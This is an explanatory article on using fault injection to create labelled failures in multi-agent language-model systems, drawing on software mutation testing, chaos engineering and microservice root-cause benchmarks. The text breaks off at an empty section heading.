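# Fault injection to produce labelled failures in multi-agent systems

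## The problem of finding which agent caused a failure

Fault injection means deliberately putting an error into a working system to see its effect. In multi-agent systems, where several language-model agents work on one task by exchanging messages and calling tools, researchers use it to produce failures whose cause they already know. They corrupt one agent's prompt, output, tool or messages in a run that would otherwise have succeeded. When the run fails, they use the record of the corruption to label the failure with the agent, the step and the kind of error. These labelled failures are used to train models that diagnose failing runs and to test how well such diagnosis works.

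Multi-agent systems fail often enough that fault injection isn't needed just to obtain failures. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) measured failure rates between 41% and 86.7% across popular multi-agent frameworks. However, failures with trustworthy explanations are scarce. Failure attribution is the task of finding these explanations by identifying the agent and step, and sometimes the kind of error, that made a run fail.

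### A run that goes wrong

Suppose a company wants to know which region had the highest infant-formula sales in the first quarter of 2024, and gives the question to three agents. A planner divides up the work, a searcher finds and opens files, and an analyst writes code to compute the answer. (The example is a simplified and partly invented version of a case that Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AgenTracer*, worked through.)

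At step 0 of the run, the planner asks for the sales file for the first quarter of 2024. At step 2, the searcher opens the previous year's file instead, which has the same columns and looks normal. At step 6, the analyst's code crashes, and at step 7 the analyst repairs it. At step 11, the analyst prints a few rows of the table with dates from 2023, but no agent mentions this. At step 12, the planner answers "North", but the right answer is "South".

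The trajectory of such a run is the ordered log of its steps, with each step's acting agent, action and result. An outcome check at the end gives a pass or a fail. Here it only compares "North" with a reference answer; for a programming task it might be a set of tests. Because the check doesn't show where the run went wrong, attribution needs its own benchmarks, as *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) explains.

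A person skimming this log would probably stop at step 6, because the crash there is the only event that looks like a failure. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, also stopped there when Zhang, Wang and colleagues gave it the original case. Claude Sonnet 4 treated the crash as a possible symptom of a deeper problem. The real cause was the file at step 2, and the evidence for it appeared only at step 11. Such gaps between where an error enters and where it shows are common. *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, a survey by Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026), treats them as a main reason why attribution is harder in multi-agent systems, because other agents build on the bad result before anyone sees that it is bad.

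### The decisive error

To say that step 2 "caused" the failure is to make a claim about a run that never happened, the one in which the searcher opened the right file. The standard definition makes that explicit. Write the trajectory as

$$\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_T),$$

where $s_t$ is the state of the system before step $t$ and $a_t$ is the action at that step. Exactly one agent acts at each step, and $\mu(t)$ is the agent acting at step $t$. The outcome function $\Omega(\tau)$ is 1 if the run succeeds and 0 if it fails. Finally, let $\mathcal{R}(\tau, t, a'_t)$ be the run that keeps everything before step $t$, replaces the mistaken action $a_t$ with a correct one, $a'_t$, and continues from there. The candidates for blame in a failed run are

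$$\mathcal{C}(\tau) = \{(\mu(t), t) : \Omega(\tau) = 0 \ \text{and}\ \Omega(\mathcal{R}(\tau, t, a'_t)) = 1\},$$

and the decisive error $(i^*, t^*)$ is the pair in $\mathcal{C}(\tau)$ with the smallest $t$. In words, it is the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failed run into a success.

In the sales example, correcting step 6 makes the code run the first time, but it still uses last year's table, so the answer is still "North". Correcting step 2 changes the answer to "South", so (searcher, 2) belongs to the set. The pair (analyst, 11) arguably belongs too, since an analyst who noticed the dates could have sent the searcher back for the other file. The rule of taking the earliest candidate selects step 2.

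This definition, from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), considers only actions that are themselves mistakes. If any improvement to any action counted as a correction, the planner could prevent the failure at step 0 by warning the searcher about the old file, and would then be blamed despite having done nothing wrong. Zhang, Wang and colleagues ask for a minimal correction that does not reveal the solution.

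The two papers also differ on what happens after the correction, and the difference is easy to miss. Zhang, Yin and colleagues adjust the later actions "to ensure correctness", whereas Zhang, Wang and colleagues let the remaining steps play out again. Imagine that the analyst had also added up the columns wrongly at step 8. If the later steps become correct automatically, fixing the file is enough and step 2 is decisive. If the analyst simply carries on and makes the same slip, fixing the file may rescue nothing, and the run may have no decisive error at all. (Readers who go to the originals should also know that Zhang, Yin and colleagues use 1 for failure, and that the printed formula in *AgenTracer* has the two outcome values the wrong way round against its own text.)

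Researchers disagree about whether every failure has a single decisive step, and about how to assign it. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assigns blame to a later verifier if checking for the error was explicitly its job.

### What it costs to label failures by hand

Zhang, Yin and colleagues also built Who&When, a dataset that much later work relies on. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, on questions from two benchmarks for general assistants, GAIA and AssistantBench. An algorithm called CaptainAgent assembled 126 of the systems, building a separate team of agents for each question, and each of these systems contributed one failure. The other 58 failures come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system. Its logs have up to 130 steps, while those of the generated systems have at most 10.

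Who&When has two parts, "algorithm-generated" and "hand-crafted". "Hand-crafted" describes the system, not the errors. In both parts, the agents failed on their own while trying to answer the question. *StepFinder* (2026) calls the Magentic-One part "manually designed scenarios", which could lead readers to think that people wrote the errors. The distinction matters here because Who&When serves as a test of whether methods developed on injected failures work on natural ones.

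Three experts spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours labelling the 184 runs, or about 27 minutes per failure. At that rate, ten thousand labels would take about 4,600 hours. The work is slow because annotators often cannot identify the cause from the log alone. If a browsing agent failed to return a fact, the annotator had to visit the website to check whether the fact was there. The experts still marked 15% to 30% of their own labels as uncertain, and settled those by discussion.

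The definition of a decisive error refers to a corrected run, but the Who&When annotators did not re-run anything and had to imagine that run from the log. They also worked from a written guideline that is looser than the formal definition. They had to pick the agent that made the most serious mistake, with allowance "for some subjectivity", even when no agent had made an obvious one. The labels are therefore careful expert judgments about the decisive error, and they are weaker evidence than measurements from actual re-runs would be.

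Zhang, Yin and colleagues used these labels to test whether a judge, meaning a general language model given a prompt but no special training, could do the experts' job. They tried three methods, in which GPT-4o read the whole log at once, read it step by step until it saw an error, or repeatedly chose the half of the log more likely to contain the error. They measured agent-level accuracy (the share of failures in which the judge names the labelled agent) and step-level accuracy (the share in which it names the exact step). The figures below are averages over both parts of the dataset, with and without the correct answer in the prompt.

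| Method | Agent-level accuracy | Step-level accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Binary search | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |

The paper's headline results, 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying the step, come from two different methods. The step-level result is only 2.6 percentage points above random guessing, which scores 11.6%. On the short logs of the algorithm-generated systems, all three methods did worse than guessing when GPT-4o did not have the correct answer. These results are from early 2025, and newer judges and specially trained models have since scored higher on the same failures.

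Incomplete logs are part of the difficulty. Who&When records what each agent produced but not what it received, and Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21% of its cases, a developer could not reliably attribute the failure from such a log. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, includes the inputs. When they removed the inputs and the system description, one method's step-level accuracy fell from 30% to 17%.

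TraceElephant is only slightly larger than Who&When, though. Its 220 failures are also natural and labelled by experts, whose first independent labels agreed only moderately well (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is perfect agreement). Hand-labelled collections for other kinds of agent are similar in size, with *CatchBench* (2026) listing sets of 170, 200 and 204 examples. A few hundred examples can serve as a test but are very few for training a model, and *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) still gives the cost and ambiguity of step-level labels as the reason to look for methods that don't need them.

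### Naming the kind of failure

One much larger collection of annotated runs, from Cemri and colleagues, labels the kinds of failure that occur in multi-agent systems rather than the agent that caused each one. Six experts read 150 trajectories, spending more than 20 hours per expert, and the team used these to develop the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which has 14 failure modes in three categories.

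| Category | Share of failures | Failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| System design issues | 44.2% | Disobeying the task specification; disobeying the role specification; repeating steps; losing the conversation history; not recognising when to stop |
| Inter-agent misalignment | 32.3% | Resetting the conversation; failing to ask for clarification; drifting off the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against one's own stated reasoning |
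| Task verification | 23.5% | Stopping too early; missing or incomplete verification; incorrect verification |

Agreement between annotators was high, with a kappa of 0.88 in the conference version. But a language model labelled most of the 1,642 trajectories in the accompanying dataset, and the set used to measure human agreement has only 21.

More importantly for attribution, a MAST label describes a run without identifying which agent or step caused the failure. An annotator might correctly label the sales example "missing or incomplete verification", since no agent checked the dates, but a developer reading that label would still not know to look at the searcher's action at step 2. The taxonomy has also proved useful as a list of errors worth injecting.

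### Injecting the error instead

Suppose the agents had instead answered the sales question correctly. An experimenter can take that successful run, go back to step 2, replace the searcher's action with one that opens last year's file, and let the agents continue. If the answer comes out as "North", the experimenter has a failed run and its label, (searcher, 2). This label by construction comes from the record of the injection, so no expert has to work it out from the log. The method therefore scales better than reading logs. Who&When Pro, a benchmark built this way, has 12,326 failures according to *ReCast* (2026), about 67 times as many as Who&When.

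The label is correct only if the injected error caused the failure. Zhang, Wang and colleagues treat this as true by definition whenever a previously successful run fails after the injection. But language-model agents can behave differently when a run is repeated. The analyst might have made a new mistake after step 2 even with the correct file, in which case the searcher is wrongly labelled as the cause of a failure that would have happened anyway.

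An injected failure can be correctly labelled and still be unrepresentative of natural failures. The searcher in the original story picked last year's file because it looked like the right one, and the log around that choice looks ordinary. An error that a model produces on instruction may be cruder, or may clash with the text around it, so that a reader can spot it without understanding the task. Results on AFTraj, one of the benchmarks in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, provide some evidence of this. AFTraj mixes injected errors with natural failures. A simple classifier that reads one turn at a time, and so cannot compare step 2 with step 11, tied with GPT-4.1 on the mixture, beating it on the injected errors and losing to it on the natural ones.

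## Fault injection in ordinary software and what it taught

Engineers planted faults in conventional software decades before anyone built systems out of language-model agents. They mostly wanted to know whether a system could cope with errors or whether its tests would catch a bug, and had little use for labelled failures themselves. But they have had longer to compare planted faults with real ones. In one field, diagnosing cloud service failures, they also built benchmarks that closely resemble those for failure attribution.

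### Testing the system, and testing the tests

In software fault injection, an experimenter puts a defect into a program, or makes one of its components fail, and runs a normal workload to see whether the rest of the system copes. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (De Rosa, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) distinguishes several outcomes. The workload may never reach the defect, which then stays dormant. The defect may run and do no visible harm, perhaps because the surrounding code catches the error. The system may also fail, sometimes without reporting an error. In OpenStack, a platform for running clouds, a request to attach a storage volume can return a success code even though the volume is unusable, and engineers only find out by writing data to the volume and reading it back. The searcher's mistake in the sales example also goes unreported.

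Mutation testing, which goes back to the 1970s, grades a test suite. A tool takes a correct program and makes many copies of it, each with one small change, such as a deleted statement or a "less than" in place of a "greater than". Engineers call these copies mutants. A test suite detects a mutant if at least one of its tests fails on it, and the suite's mutation score is

$$\text{mutation score} = \frac{D_m}{N_m},$$

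where $D_m$ is the number of mutants that the suite detects and $N_m$ is the number that behave differently from the original program. (Some changes make no difference to what the program does, so no test could detect them.) A low score means that the tests would let many small bugs through.

Mutation testing and fault injection call for different faults. De Rosa and colleagues point out that a mutant can be useful for grading tests without resembling the defects that remain in deployed software after testing.

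One use of mutants closely resembles failure attribution. Researchers developing methods to find the faulty line of a program often test them on mutants, because they know which line they changed. In *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) note that this practice assumes a method that locates artificial faults will also locate real ones. Anyone who develops an attribution method on injected failures makes the same assumption.

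### Chaos engineering

Chaos engineering is fault injection on a live service with real users. It grew out of Chaos Monkey, a Netflix tool that randomly shuts down virtual machines running the company's services. Netflix announced the tool's public release in a July 2012 blog post, cited in *A Platform for Automating Chaos Experiments* (2017). The tool was meant to push engineers to design services that survive the loss of any one machine, and it ran only during working hours so that someone could respond if a service failed. *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017) reports that this worked and that all Netflix engineers now routinely design for such losses. Netflix went on to larger disturbances, including a monthly exercise called Chaos Kong that simulates the loss of an entire Amazon data-centre region.

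From this experience they drew four principles:

- State a hypothesis about the system's steady state.
- Vary events that happen in the real world, such as crashed servers, slow networks or malformed responses.
- Experiment on the production system.
- Automate the experiments so that they run continuously.

*Principles of Chaos Engineering*, an online statement of the discipline last updated in 2019, adds a duty to keep the harm to customers small.

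The steady state is a predictable output that engineers can measure from outside the system. Netflix uses the number of videos that users start per second. Processor load is unsuitable because a service can be under strain while its users notice nothing. Proponents argue for experimenting in production because a test environment never fully reproduces production conditions, including how real users behave. Practitioners seem less keen on this principle than on the others. *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (2025), a review of writing on chaos engineering, found relatively few sources that cover it.

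### One experiment from start to finish

*Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) explains how Netflix's platform runs an experiment, using the company's "bookmarks" service as an example. This service records where each viewer stopped watching.

1. The engineer states a hypothesis: if bookmarks fails, people can still watch videos, although they can't resume from where they left off.
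2. The engineer specifies the fault (calls to bookmarks return an error) and the service to observe (the API service, which makes those calls).
3. The platform creates two small copies of the API service's cluster. If the original has 180 servers, each copy has two.
4. The platform randomly assigns 1% of active users to a treatment group and another 1% to a control group, and sends each group's requests to its own small cluster. Only the treatment group's requests carry an instruction to fail calls to bookmarks.
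5. During the experiment, the platform counts successful and failed video starts every second. If the users in the experiment suffer too much, it stops early.
6. At the end, the platform removes the fault and the extra clusters, and a statistical tool compares the two groups.

The control users also move to a new, small cluster. If the move itself causes problems, it affects both groups equally, so any remaining difference between them comes from the fault. For agents, the equivalent control is to re-run a trajectory from the same point without the injected error.

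A control group doesn't remove chance differences, though. Netflix's engineers found that one malfunctioning device that kept sending errors could make its whole group look worse. The counts were so noisy that they had to substantially raise the error threshold for stopping an experiment.

They also learned that surviving an injected fault gives limited reassurance. In one experiment, they made calls to another service return errors, and the rest of the system coped well. But in a real incident, none of that service's servers appeared in the directory that other services use to find them. The injection tool could produce only one type of error at each point, so the experiment hadn't tested this failure.

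One way to choose more realistic faults is to copy those that already occur. *Maximizing Error Injection Realism for Chaos Engineering with System Calls* (Zhang, Morin and colleagues, 2020) presents Phoebe, a tool that does this for system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system. Phoebe records which system calls fail in a running application, with which error code and how often. It then injects the same errors at a higher rate. If an error is very rare, Phoebe raises its rate to a fixed low level such as 1%. If the rate fluctuates, Phoebe uses the highest level it has observed, and if the rate is steady, it multiplies it by a constant.

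Phoebe recorded 84 million naturally failing calls in an email server and a file-downloading program, and derived 65 error models from those calls. The types of error are realistic, but their frequency is deliberately unrealistic. The method can't inject an error that nobody has yet observed.

### When the system survives

Chaos engineers hope the system will withstand the fault, but they learn something either way. If the number of video starts holds steady, they have more confidence in the system, and if it drops, they have found a weakness to repair. Someone collecting labelled failures needs the system to fail, because if it withstands the fault, the run contains no failure to attribute. The retries and fallbacks that chaos experiments are meant to check therefore make labelled failures harder to collect. Chaos tools built for agents also mainly test survival, so their output is not automatically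 a set of labelled failures.

A large share of injected faults can have no visible effect. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark*, injected 9,152 faults into Train-Ticket, an open-source ticket-booking system made of 50 small services that call one another. Users would have noticed nothing in 84.4% of cases. Many faults were in code that the simulated users never triggered. Extra load on processors or memory almost never had an effect, because too little left the service running normally and too much led the operating system to kill the process generating it. Aborting requests between services caused a visible failure every time.

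Fang and colleagues kept only the 1,430 faults that users would have noticed. A dataset of failures needs such a filter to exclude successes, but filtering changes the mix of faults. The remaining faults are those the system cannot tolerate, and they may not occur in the same proportions in practice. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their filter also treats faults that cause subtle but real degradation as if they had no effect.

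### Do planted bugs behave like real ones?

Software engineers tested the realism of planted bugs most directly in mutation testing. In *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005) asked whether a test suite catches about the same share of mutants as of real bugs. They used eight C programs. One, called Space, came from the European Space Agency and had 38 real faults found during testing and use. The other seven were small programs into which experienced engineers had planted faults by hand, trying to make them realistic.

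For each program, they drew 5,000 random test suites of 100 tests each from a large pool and calculated the shares of mutants and faults that each suite detected. On Space, the median suite detected 75% of the mutants and 76% of the real faults. On the other seven programs, the suites detected more of the mutants than of the hand-planted faults, by 6 to 34 percentage points on average. So the mutants were about as hard to detect as the real faults, while the faults that experts had tried to make realistic were too hard to detect.

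The way the hand-planted faults were selected may explain much of this difference, so it does not necessarily mean that people are bad at inventing realistic bugs. The researchers who first assembled those faults threw out about 38% of the candidates because too many tests detected them, and another 18% because too few did. The good result for mutants comes from a single program, a limitation that Andrews and colleagues stress. It also holds only on average. Across test suites, the share of real faults detected varied from 53% to 97%, while the share of mutants detected varied only from 65% to 82%.

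Just and colleagues used far more real bugs. They searched the histories of five open-source Java programs for bug fixes and kept 357 bugs that they could reproduce and separate from unrelated changes. They also generated 230,000 mutants. Developers who fix a bug usually add a test that would have caught it, so researchers can compare the test suite with and without that test. If mutants are a good substitute for real bugs, the suite with the new test should also detect more mutants.

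For 73% of the bugs, adding a test that detected the bug also allowed the test suite to detect at least one more mutant. This is partly because a test that reaches new code will detect mutants there whatever the bug was. Among the added tests that reached no new code, 59% still detected at least one more mutant, but typically only a few. In a separate experiment with automatically generated test suites, those that detected more mutants were also more likely to detect the real bug. This correlation was stronger than the correlation between code coverage and detecting the bug.

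For the other 95 bugs, the new test detected no additional mutants. Just and colleagues read through all 95 and judged that better mutation rules could cover 32 of them. In one of these, a programmer had searched for the first dot in a name instead of the last. For the remaining 63, more than a sixth of all the bugs in the study, the researchers saw no obvious rule that would produce a matching mutant.

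Both studies therefore support using mutants to compare test suites, except for the sizeable share of bugs that small edits can't imitate. Neither tested whether a method that locates planted faults will also locate real ones, which is the assumption that matters most for attribution. A planted fault could be realistic enough to test whether a method detects that something is wrong, but still too easy to locate to test whether it can find the source of a real failure.

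Software fault injection also has a realism problem. De Rosa and colleagues, citing *On Fault Representativeness of Software Fault Injection* (Natella, Cotroneo and colleagues, 2013), warn that arbitrary code changes may not reflect the defects developers make and can lead to misleading conclusions. Tools usually address this by injecting faults from a catalogue of patterns found in studies of real bugs, such as a missing function call or a wrong parameter. De Rosa and colleagues compared one such tool, ProFIPy, with two language models, Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder, which they had fine-tuned on 5,007 real Python bugs. They asked each model to put a single realistic fault into a given function, then ran the altered code in two OpenStack services.

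In the 37 functions where all three injectors produced usable faults, they caused similar numbers of visible failures (19 for ProFIPy, 18 for DeepSeek and 22 for Qwen), but the types differed. In the 20 of these functions that belong to Nova, the service that runs virtual machines, ProFIPy caused one crash of the whole service and seven silent failures. DeepSeek caused six crashes and two silent failures, and Qwen caused five crashes and four silent failures.

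De Rosa and colleagues link the difference to the size of the edits. ProFIPy usually changes one expression or statement, so the program keeps running and can pass a bad state on to other components. The language models often rewrote more of the function, and the service sometimes failed to start. Automatic checks confirmed that their code would compile, but not that it contained only one fault. With so few cases, the exact counts mean little. The study also compared the injectors with one another, not with real OpenStack incidents, so it can't show which is more realistic. It does show that training on real bugs and asking for a realistic one doesn't ensure a small fault that leaves the program running, which is a reason to check the errors that language models write for agents as well.

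### A simple rule on microservice benchmarks

Large online services such as Netflix consist of many small programs, called microservices, and a fault in one can cause symptoms in others. Root-cause analysis is the task of finding the service where the fault began. It is the closest equivalent to failure attribution in conventional software, with services in place of agents, and its researchers also get their labels by injecting faults. *RCAEval* (Pham, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), for example, contains 735 failure cases from three microservice systems.

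Fang and colleagues suspected that benchmarks of this kind were too easy, so they wrote a deliberately crude method, SimpleRCA, to check. It raises an alert when a service's measurements leave their normal range, when its response time rises to several times the usual level, or when its logs contain many words like "error". It then names the service with the most alerts as the cause. SimpleRCA doesn't use information about which service calls which, so it can't trace a fault from one to another. They ran it on RCAEval and three other collections (Nezha, Eadro and AIOps-2021), and took the results of the published methods from earlier papers. The table gives the share of cases in which each method's first guess was correct.

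| Benchmark and system | Published method | Published method's accuracy | SimpleRCA's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCAEval 2, Online Boutique | BARO | 14% | 47% |
| RCAEval 2, Train-Ticket | BARO | 67% | 80% |
| RCAEval 2, Sock Shop | BARO | 14% | 24% |
| RCAEval 3, Online Boutique | BARO | 0% | 30% |
| RCAEval 3, Train-Ticket | BARO | 50% | 83% |
| RCAEval 3, Sock Shop | BARO | 0% | 83% |
| Nezha, Train-Ticket | Nezha | 87% | 93% |
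| Nezha, Online Boutique | Nezha | 93% | 91% |
| Eadro, Train-Ticket | Eadro | 99% | 81% |
| Eadro, SocialNetwork | Eadro | 97% | 83% |
| AIOps-2021 | ART | 72% | 63% |

SimpleRCA wins seven of the eleven comparisons, but six of those wins are over BARO, which uses only numerical measurements, while SimpleRCA also reads logs and request records. It wins one of five comparisons against methods that combine several types of data, so Fang and colleagues' phrase "matches or surpasses" is a little generous. They attribute Eadro's lead to large overlaps between its training and test cases, which is a different flaw in the benchmark. Still, a rule this crude should not come close to methods designed to trace how faults spread.

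The injected faults explain this. Fang and colleagues sorted 737 cases by where clear symptoms appeared. In 68%, only the service with the injected fault showed any. In another 18%, no service did, so there was little for any method to find. Only 14% had stronger symptoms in another service than in the faulty one. The number of alerts was therefore a good cue, meaning a surface feature that predicts the label without any check of how the error affected the rest of the run. A similar rule would wrongly attribute the crash in the sales example to the analyst.

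Fang and colleagues built their Train-Ticket benchmark to be harder, with longer chains of calls between services and more varied faults. On its 1,430 failures, eleven published methods identified the source of the failure on their first guess only 21% of the time on average, and the best reached 37%. SimpleRCA, which counts alerts, fell to 28%. But when each method could name five services, SimpleRCA included the right one in 80% of cases, more than any of the published methods.

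A benchmark can also produce low scores without being realistic. Almost every method failed completely on some fault types, such as shifted system clocks, and Fang and colleagues suggest that the recorded data may not contain enough information to diagnose these faults. The failures are also still injected, and their mix may not match the mix in production.

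## Choosing what to corrupt: prompts, outputs, tools or messages

The difficulty of a microservice benchmark depended largely on which faults its makers injected. Experimenters who inject faults into agents must also choose which faults to use, starting with where the fault enters the system. In the sales example, an experimenter who starts from a successful run could produce the wrong answer, "North", in at least five ways.

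| Where the fault enters | What the experimenter does | What the label can name |
|---|---|---|
| The searcher's prompt | Adds a line saying that the 2023 file holds the current figures | The searcher, but no particular step |
| The searcher's output | Turns its request for the 2024 file into one for the 2023 file | The searcher at step 2 |
| A tool's result | Returns the 2023 file although the searcher asked for 2024 | The tool call at step 2 |
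| A message in transit | Removes the South's rows from the table on its way to the analyst | The link between searcher and analyst |
| The connection to the language model | Cuts off the analyst's list of regional totals before it reaches the South | One call to the model |

All five runs end with the same wrong answer, but an agent takes a wrong action in only the first two. The standard definition of a decisive error covers only agents' mistaken actions, so it provides no natural label for the other three failures.

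### Prompts and memory

*MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a framework for injecting faults into multi-agent systems, divides faults into 15 types, of which eight are errors within one agent and seven are errors of coordination.

| Group | Category | Fault types | Method of injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within an agent | Planning | Unworkable plan; missing key information | Rewriting the agent's output |
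| Within an agent | Memory | Lost history; over-compressed context | Trimming the agent's history |
| Within an agent | Reasoning | Hallucination | Rewriting the agent's output |
| Within an agent | Action | Wrong tool; wrong argument values; malformed arguments | Rewriting the agent's output |
| Coordination | Configuration | Ambiguous role; blind trust | Editing an agent's system prompt |
| Coordination | Instruction | Contradictory task; vague task | Editing the user's request |
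| Coordination | Communication | Messages returned to their sender; duplicated messages; messages sent to unrelated agents | Rerouting messages |

An experimenter corrupts a prompt by editing it before the run begins. Jia and colleagues edit both the system prompt, which contains an agent's standing instructions, and the user's request. In the system prompt, they merge two conflicting roles, such as developer and tester, or tell the agent to accept everything that another agent sends. They use a language model to add a contradiction to the user's request or make its wording vague, so that "Sort by revenue descending" becomes "Organize the data appropriately".

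An agent with a corrupted prompt makes the mistake itself and in its own words, so its log should read fairly naturally. But the label is less precise. A searcher with a misleading prompt might open the wrong file at step 2, open it later or ignore the bad line, so someone has to find the step where it went wrong afterwards. If the log includes prompts, a reader can simply look for the odd instruction, but a log of only what agents produce, as in Who&When, leaves out the original cause.

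Labels are even harder to assign when the experimenter edits the user's request. If the edit removes the year from the sales question, the searcher can reasonably open either file. An outcome check that still expects "South" may then fail a run in which no agent made a mistake.

Memory faults also make it hard to assign blame fairly. Suppose the experimenter deletes the planner's message about 2024 from the searcher's history, and the searcher opens the 2023 file. Anyone reading the full log can see that the planner mentioned the year and will probably blame the searcher for ignoring it. But the searcher never had the message, so the dataset's designer has to decide whether to blame it anyway.

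### An agent's output

An experimenter can also let an agent work normally and alter its output before another agent or a tool receives it. When the alteration requires understanding the task, Jia and colleagues give the output to GPT-5-mini with a template for the fault. The model might replace a correct fact with a plausible false one, or swap the tool "calculator" for "web_search". Simple code is enough for other faults, such as deleting a bracket so that a tool call no longer parses.

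This method gives the most precise labels, each consisting of an agent, a step and a kind of error. In the sales example, the searcher asks for the 2024 file, the interceptor changes the year, and the label is (searcher, 2).

However, the searcher's model chose the right file. If the log still contains its reasoning ("I need the first quarter of 2024") next to a request for 2023, the mismatch is a clue to which step was injected. The searcher may also detect that it received the wrong file and repeat its request. Jia and colleagues report that 99% of their injections succeeded, meaning that the fault entered the run as intended, whether or not it caused the run to fail.

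### A tool's result

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting language models to other software. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) presents MCP-Injector, a program that sits between the agent and the tool server. It can return an error without contacting the server, delay the result, withhold it or change its contents. It works without changes to the agent or the tool.

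If MCP-Injector returned the wrong year's table in the sales example, the log would contain a correct request followed by an incorrect result. No agent would be at fault at step 2. An attribution method might still attribute the failure to the analyst, who printed the 2023 dates at step 11 without flagging them, but that would be fair only if checking the data was the analyst's job.

*When Agentic Executions Fail* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by labelling the affected component, such as a tool call, instead of an agent. Its benchmark, AgentChaosBench, covers only faults in the agents' surroundings, not reasoning errors. A dataset that includes both kinds of failure needs "no agent" as a possible label. Otherwise, a model trained on it learns to attribute tool faults to whichever agent called the broken tool.

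MCP-Injector bases its mix of faults on real ones, as does Phoebe, a tool that copies the errors that occur in a running program. Iannillo and colleagues collected 57,240 discussion threads from the public repositories of 1,774 tool servers and used GPT-4o to classify them. In their final mix, 71.2% of failures were explicit error messages, 19.1% were wrong or malformed results without an error message, and 9.7% were delayed or missing responses. These are shares of reported failures, and people can only report what they notice, so silent errors may well make up more than 19.1% of actual failures. MCP-Injector's silent errors are also fairly crude. It replaces random characters or words, or turns text into a number, whereas the searcher's wrong file was a normal table.

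Iannillo and colleagues tried this mix on 25 tasks, with three agent frameworks and two sizes of the same open model. The average task-completion score given by a judge fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, and the larger model was no more resistant than the smaller one. Yet 88% to 97% of the runs finished, depending on the framework and model, and many of them produced a poor answer. Anyone collecting failures from such runs therefore has to choose a score below which a run counts as failed. In 55 of the 450 runs, no fault took effect, in some cases because the agent never called a tool.

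Milder tool faults produce few failures. In Gupta (2025), in *ReliabilityBench*, the list includes timeouts, rate limits (refusals because of too many requests), incomplete responses, changed data formats and outdated data. Agents completed 79 of 80 runs with timeouts, 78 with incomplete responses, 77 with a mixture and 75 with rate limits. Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most harm, but a difference of two to four runs is weak evidence for that. With only 11 failures in 320 runs, this would also be a slow way to build a dataset. (The study used Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, which are now old models.)

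A lost response is harder to label when the tool changes something outside the system. Suppose the analyst orders more stock, the order goes through, and the confirmation gets lost. Repeating the call may order the stock twice, but the analyst can't safely assume that the first order worked. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) studied such cases by replaying 96 recorded model responses through several versions of a runtime, the software that carries out an agent's tool calls. Each of the simpler runtimes duplicated an action in 117 of the 200 cases where a crash or a repeated request could cause this. A version that recorded every action and gave it an identifier known to the target system duplicated none.

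When Xu disabled the runtime's check with the target system after a crash, none of the 100 crashes just after the action produced a duplicate, but what had happened remained unresolved in all of them. The agent's own log may therefore not be enough to label this kind of failure. Xu kept a separate record at the target, and experimenters who inject lost responses need one too.

### A message in transit

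In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) intercept messages after one agent produces them and before another reads them. Their taxonomy of communication faults has 29 categories. Twenty are technical causes, such as a lost network packet or a broken connection, and two are broad types of consequence for the system. The other seven describe what the receiving agent sees: a message that is late, missing, changed in meaning, incomplete, repeated, out of order or outdated, or wrongly structured.

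Technical faults often produce no visible symptom because networks detect and repair many of them. Zhou and colleagues recorded no effect on the messages that agents received in 36% of 3,600 runs with injected lower-level faults. They therefore injected the symptoms directly in their main experiment, which is also the practical choice for someone who wants labelled failures.

If an interceptor removes the South's rows from the sales table after the searcher sends it, the searcher's message was correct and the analyst correctly adds up the rows that arrive. A log of outputs alone would show a complete table followed by a wrong total, and most readers would blame the analyst. If the log also recorded inputs, they could compare the table sent with the table received and locate the fault between the agents.

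The main experiment used 100 tasks, from online shopping to repairing software. Of the 15,882 runs in which a fault took effect, 80.2% failed. That figure partly reflects a strict definition of success, since some tasks required the right evidence as well as the right answer. One run produced the correct answer but counted as a failure because an agent had accepted a message without three required pieces of evidence. If runs were judged only by their answers, this one would not be labelled a failure.

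"Flat" teams completed 53.0% of tasks despite the faults, compared with 3.3% for sequential teams and 3.2% for hierarchical ones. But the flat teams in this experiment had a second path that carried an untouched copy of the worker's findings straight to the agent that made the final decision. In a follow-up test where the fault reached every path, flat teams failed all 18 runs. The advantage came from the spare copy, and a flat team without one might do no better than the others.

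Huang, Zhou and colleagues studied team structure before these benchmarks appeared. Their 2024 paper, *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, used an injection method called AutoInject. According to Jia and colleagues' summary of the work, how a fault spreads depends on how the team is organised.

Zhou and colleagues also found that the timing of a fault matters because agents can sometimes fetch lost information again. In 110 runs, a tool's observation went missing while sequential or hierarchical teams worked on website-administration tasks. The team later obtained another table in 82 of these runs, and 74 of those succeeded. All 28 runs without a later table failed. When the final handover of evidence went missing instead, the teams could not look again and never succeeded. An experimenter who injects a fault early in a run may therefore get fewer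 failures, at least from teams that can repeat their steps.

### The connection to the language model

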